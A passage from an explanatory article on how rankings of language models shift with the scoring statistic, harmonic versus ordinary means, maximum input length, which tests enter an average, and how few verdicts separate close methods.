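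The top-ranked system can change often even though few pairs of systems change order. Some of these evaluations include more than 50 systems, which form over a thousand pairs, and swapping the top two is enough to change which one ranks first. Such a swap is likely when the top systems have similar scores.

Mean scores and Bradley–Terry also disagree less than Elo and Bradley–Terry do, even though Elo and Bradley–Terry both use only which system wins each item. Those two order 16% of pairs differently and put different systems first in 38% of evaluations. Elo's results also depend partly on the order in which the items arrive. Some of the 40% therefore reflects how easily the top-ranked system changes, rather than a deep conflict between margins and majorities.

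In some datasets, though, the conflict is systematic. For image captions scored with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text, the mean and Bradley–Terry always chose different best systems. With ROUGE, a similar formula, they differed only 3% of the time. In one collection of summaries from 2009, the mean, the median and Bradley–Terry agreed on the best system under all five kinds of scoring formula in the published breakdown. Noise is unlikely to produce disagreement every time in one dataset and none in another.

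Larger test sets reduced the disagreement, as they would if noise caused part of it. But the share of pairs on which Bradley–Terry disagreed with the mean or median stopped falling at around 10%, so more prompts will make each statistic more precise without making them agree on every pair.

### When the formula hardly matters

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, found much more stability when they changed how they combined scores. They tested 26 finished models from different developers on long inputs, such as documents and code repositories. The test covers three categories (basic operations such as finding a fact, practical tasks such as answering questions, and an overall assessment), and the final score is their harmonic mean,

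score = 3 / (1/B + 1/C + 1/S),

where B, C and S are the average scores in the three categories. A harmonic mean penalises uneven results, so one might expect it to rank models differently from an ordinary average. Huang and colleagues report that the ranking is robust to other ways of combining the categories.

Arithmetic explains why. For moderately uneven scores,

harmonic mean ≈ ordinary mean − variance / ordinary mean.

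A model that scores 80 in each of three categories has a harmonic mean of 80. One that scores 95, 80 and 65 has the same ordinary mean and a harmonic mean of 78.1, even though its scores span 30 points. Switching from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean can therefore reverse the ranking of two such models only if their ordinary means are within about two points of each other.

Raising the maximum input length from 128,000 to one million tokens had a much larger effect, changing the positions of 20 of the 26 models, seven of them by at least two places. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth and lost over 15 points, far more than the confidence intervals of one or two points. Its score for finding information dropped from 88 to 47, although it remained excellent at learning from examples in the prompt.

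The two scores mostly measure performance at different lengths. Each is the area under a curve of performance against length, so an interval counts in proportion to the number of tokens it spans. About 88% of the weight in the million-token score falls on lengths beyond 128,000 tokens, which the shorter-range score excludes. Huang and colleagues found that the rankings stayed stable when they changed the weights of the lengths within each range, so the rankings depended on whether the test included the longest inputs.

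Other rankings have also held. The top of the Arena ranking stayed the same under Ameli and colleagues' 12 models of votes, and Broadwater's two models kept the same order under three definitions of failure.

Peyrard and colleagues also looked for real cases in which adding a third system changes the order of two others under Bradley–Terry. They could construct an example with three test items, but found none in their data when they used more than ten. Gordienko and colleagues found frequent reversals, but their rankings combined only three measures, so a change in one could change the result. With hundreds of prompts, each prompt has much less influence.

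A ranking is easy to reverse when the scores are close. In Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues' test of Saudi dialect and culture, weighting the prompts differently swapped the top two models.

### One mathematics test that decides an average

A ranking that is stable under one formula can still depend heavily on which tests go into it. Meng and colleagues also ran their models on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and published the average. One of the tests, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. Another, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table gives results for the first Llama 3 Instruct comparison, with the average recalculated to leave out GSM8K:

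| Method | Average of six tests | Average without GSM8K | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 54.0 |
| Starting model | 66.9 | 66.5 | 68.7 | 51.7 |
| DPO | 65.9 | 69.1 | 49.8 | 59.0 |
| SimPO | 65.3 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| R-DPO | 65.2 | 69.4 | 43.9 | 60.3 |

Dropping GSM8K from the six tests changes the overall ranking of the ten models. R-DPO moves from last to first, the starting model from fifth to last, and CPO from first to the lower half.

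GSM8K has this much influence because the methods' scores differ most on it, spanning 25 points, compared with nine on TruthfulQA and between 1.6 and 3.3 on each of the other four tests. An average weights each test equally, but the test with the widest spread determines most of the order. In ATLAS, by contrast, removing any one of the seven abilities tested at different lengths produced a ranking that correlated at 0.96 or higher with the original.

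The average would be seriously misleading for someone interested in honesty. All nine methods improved on the starting model's TruthfulQA score, and SimPO improved it most. SimPO ranks ninth on the average because it lost 18 points in mathematics. The average shows neither the gain nor the loss. A developer might reasonably accept this trade for a general assistant but not for a mathematics tutor.

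### How few verdicts separate two methods

Removing a few verdicts can also change a ranking, even if the statistic stays the same. Suppose two methods are compared with the same baseline on N prompts, and each verdict is either a win or a loss. A lead of L percentage points is then L × N / 100 extra wins. Deleting a prompt on which the leader won and the other method lost reduces that lead by one win.

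In the first Llama 3 Instruct comparison, DPO's raw lead over R-DPO was 0.1 points, so deleting one or two of the 805 prompts would probably reverse their order. SimPO led DPO by 2.6 points, and reversing that order would take about 22 deletions. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO led CPO by six points, and reversing that order would take about 49 deletions.

In a large arena, the share of votes that must be removed to change the leader can be far smaller. For example, a hypothetical arena might have a million votes on 100 models, with each model in 20,000 comparisons against similar opponents. Suppose the leader has won 12,000 of its comparisons (60.0%) and the runner-up 11,980 (59.9%). Deleting 20 votes in which the leader beat the runner-up would leave them level, and deleting 21, about 0.002% of all votes, would put the runner-up first.

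The tiny percentage makes the arena sound more fragile than it is, because the 21 votes have to be chosen deliberately. Deleting 21 at random would almost never have the same effect. The lead was also too small to trust, since each win rate has a standard error of about 0.35 points. Most of the million votes concern other models and provide little evidence about which of these two is better.

Length control is a much larger change than deleting a few votes. The 7.8-point swing between CPO and R-DPO equals about 63 of the 805 verdicts. Collecting more votes would eventually separate two arena leaders that differ slightly in strength, but it would only give a more precise estimate of the difference between CPO's raw and length-controlled results.
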